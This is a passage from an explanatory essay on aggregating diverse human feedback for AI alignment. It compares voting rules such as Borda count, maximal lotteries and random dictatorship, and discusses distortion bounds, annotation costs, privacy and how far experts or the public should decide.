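The experiment has four fixed replies, which makes it far simpler than conversation. Small groups also require more data because the error bound depends on the number of users sampled from each group. For the same error bound, a group with 3% of users needs a total sample about 17 times as large as a group with 50%. The system must also know which groups a user belongs to, and many people would rather not tell a chatbot that.

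### Choosing a voting rule

When everyone must get the same reply, the developer needs a rule for choosing it. Social choice theory studies such rules. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use the theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the theory also shows when existing alignment methods must fail.

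The standard method already follows a voting rule called Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on randomly chosen pairs ranks replies by the average probability that a reply beats each of the others. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies to the career prompt in the order brisk, gentle, vague, and the other 40% rank them gentle, vague, brisk. The brisk reply beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. The gentle reply beats the brisk one 40% of the time and the vague one every time, so its average is 70%. The gentle reply therefore ranks first, although most annotators prefer the brisk one.

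The brisk reply would win if the vague reply, which nobody ranks first, were removed, so the choice of candidate replies can decide the result even when every annotator answers honestly. Annotators also have a reason to answer dishonestly. If the 60% pretended to prefer the vague reply to the gentle one, the gentle reply's average would fall to 40% and the brisk reply would win.

| Rule | Reply in the example | Information needed |
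|---|---|---|
| Borda count (standard reward model, no penalty) | gentle | comparisons |
| Maximal lottery (a mix of replies that no other mix beats) | brisk | comparisons |
| Random dictatorship (a random person's first choice) | brisk 60%, gentle 40% | first choices |
| Best single reply for the worst-served group | gentle, which neither group ranks last | groups and strength of preference |
| Personalisation | each group's favourite | each user's group |

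*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the first three rules on four properties. Two of these are that a reply's probability reflects the share of people who rank it first, and that no group can gain too much by misreporting its preferences. Random dictatorship has all four properties, while Borda count and maximal lotteries lack these two. But random dictatorship can't be computed from pairwise comparisons alone, because populations with different first choices can produce the same percentages for every pair. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate which first choices are compatible with the comparisons and use them to build a roughly proportional rule. A dataset builder can make this easier by having each annotator pick the best of several replies, as in Community Alignment.

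Comparisons also reveal little about how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an award for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users value general advice at 0.50 and advice about the grant at 0.45, while the other 20% value general advice at 0.30 and grant advice at 1.00. The grant advice has the higher average value, 0.56 against 0.46, but it loses the comparison because 80% of users prefer the general advice.

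Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the ratio between the best possible average and the one a method achieves its distortion. In the Pell Grant example it is 0.56/0.46, or about 1.2. Let k measure how reliably people choose the reply they value more. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ),

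which is about 2.5 when k is 5. Nash learning from human feedback, which is based on maximal lotteries, achieves this limit. For large k, the standard method's worst case is about twice as bad or more, and it can be exponentially worse when a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. These are worst cases, so they do not show how much satisfaction today's chatbots lose. Gölz and colleagues add that Chatbot Arena's ranking is effectively a Borda count, so the same concern applies to leaderboards.

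No single rule suits every kind of question. Pooling makes sense for questions of fact, and personalisation makes sense for tone and length as long as users can choose their own settings. When a public needs a single policy, the developer should choose a rule before seeing the results and publish how each group voted.

### Objections

Collecting preferences from a representative sample of people costs more than having a model label the data. PRISM's participants worked for 70 minutes on average, so a sample of 3,000 people would take 3,500 hours. That would cost £31,500 at PRISM's rate of £9 an hour, or between $98,000 and $315,000 at Community Alignment's rates, excluding recruitment, translation and staff. The model-generated labels for Tülu 3's 271,000 prompts cost about $10,000. Many university groups cannot afford the difference, although a company that trains large models can.

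Spending a fixed budget on more people usually helps more than spending it on extra labels from each person. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) shows that with a fixed number of annotators, some error remains however many labels each one provides. Suppose differences between people account for a fifth of the variance on an evenly split question. With 30,000 judgements, 300 people making 100 each would give a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for 3,000 people making ten each.

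The number of people who rate each item matters too. On DICES, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that, by one measure, the best number rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across conversations. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the best way to divide a labelling budget depends on the goal, and cites work in which large budgets favoured labelling more items over relabelling the same ones. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) recommends using fewer annotators on items where people agree, and predicts disagreement from the text with moderate success. But its models often underestimated disagreement on the items that divided people most, so some randomly chosen items should still go to the full panel.

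Privacy is harder to reconcile with detailed weighting. Age, religion, ethnicity and region together can identify someone, especially in a small group. Removing those traits and publishing only the weights does not always prevent this. In the equal allocation above, a weight of 0.15 would reveal that someone belonged to the smallest group. When a community faces political risk or discrimination, Zaghouani recommends tiered access, with less detail for the public than for vetted researchers. Conversations can also identify people, so Zhang and colleagues told Community Alignment's annotators to leave personal information out of their prompts. That rule probably removed some of the requests in which personal circumstances matter most.

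Quotas may also seem to turn people into spokesmen for their group, and the wording of the question can encourage this. Asking someone to answer "as a representative of the community" invites them to guess what others think. Community Alignment instead asked annotators for their own opinions. Larger samples also help, because 600 people from a small group reveal its internal disagreements better than 90 do. If a trait does not predict any judgements that matter, the builder can stop stratifying by it in the next round.

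A representative sample can also favour a harmful reply. Ferrara and colleagues proved that more votes will not expose a prejudice that everyone shares. If a developer treats annotators' judgments as evidence, it can accept that most people hold a view and still refuse to train on it. If it has given a panel authority to decide, it should set limits in advance, such as a ban on replies that demean an ethnic group. Otherwise the developer could follow the panel only when they agree, and still present the result as the public's choice. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", because responsibility appears to pass to the annotators while the developer keeps control.

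Experts should decide some questions, such as whether a reply gives the right dose of a medicine, rather than a majority vote of the public. But experts are a sample too, and pharmacists trained in one country may follow guidelines that do not apply in another. Expertise can also come from experience. Coyne argues that outsiders may fail to anticipate some harms, drawing on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. A patient who has had to choose between medicine and rent may notice, when a pharmacist does not, that a reply with the right dose only helps people who can afford the prescription.
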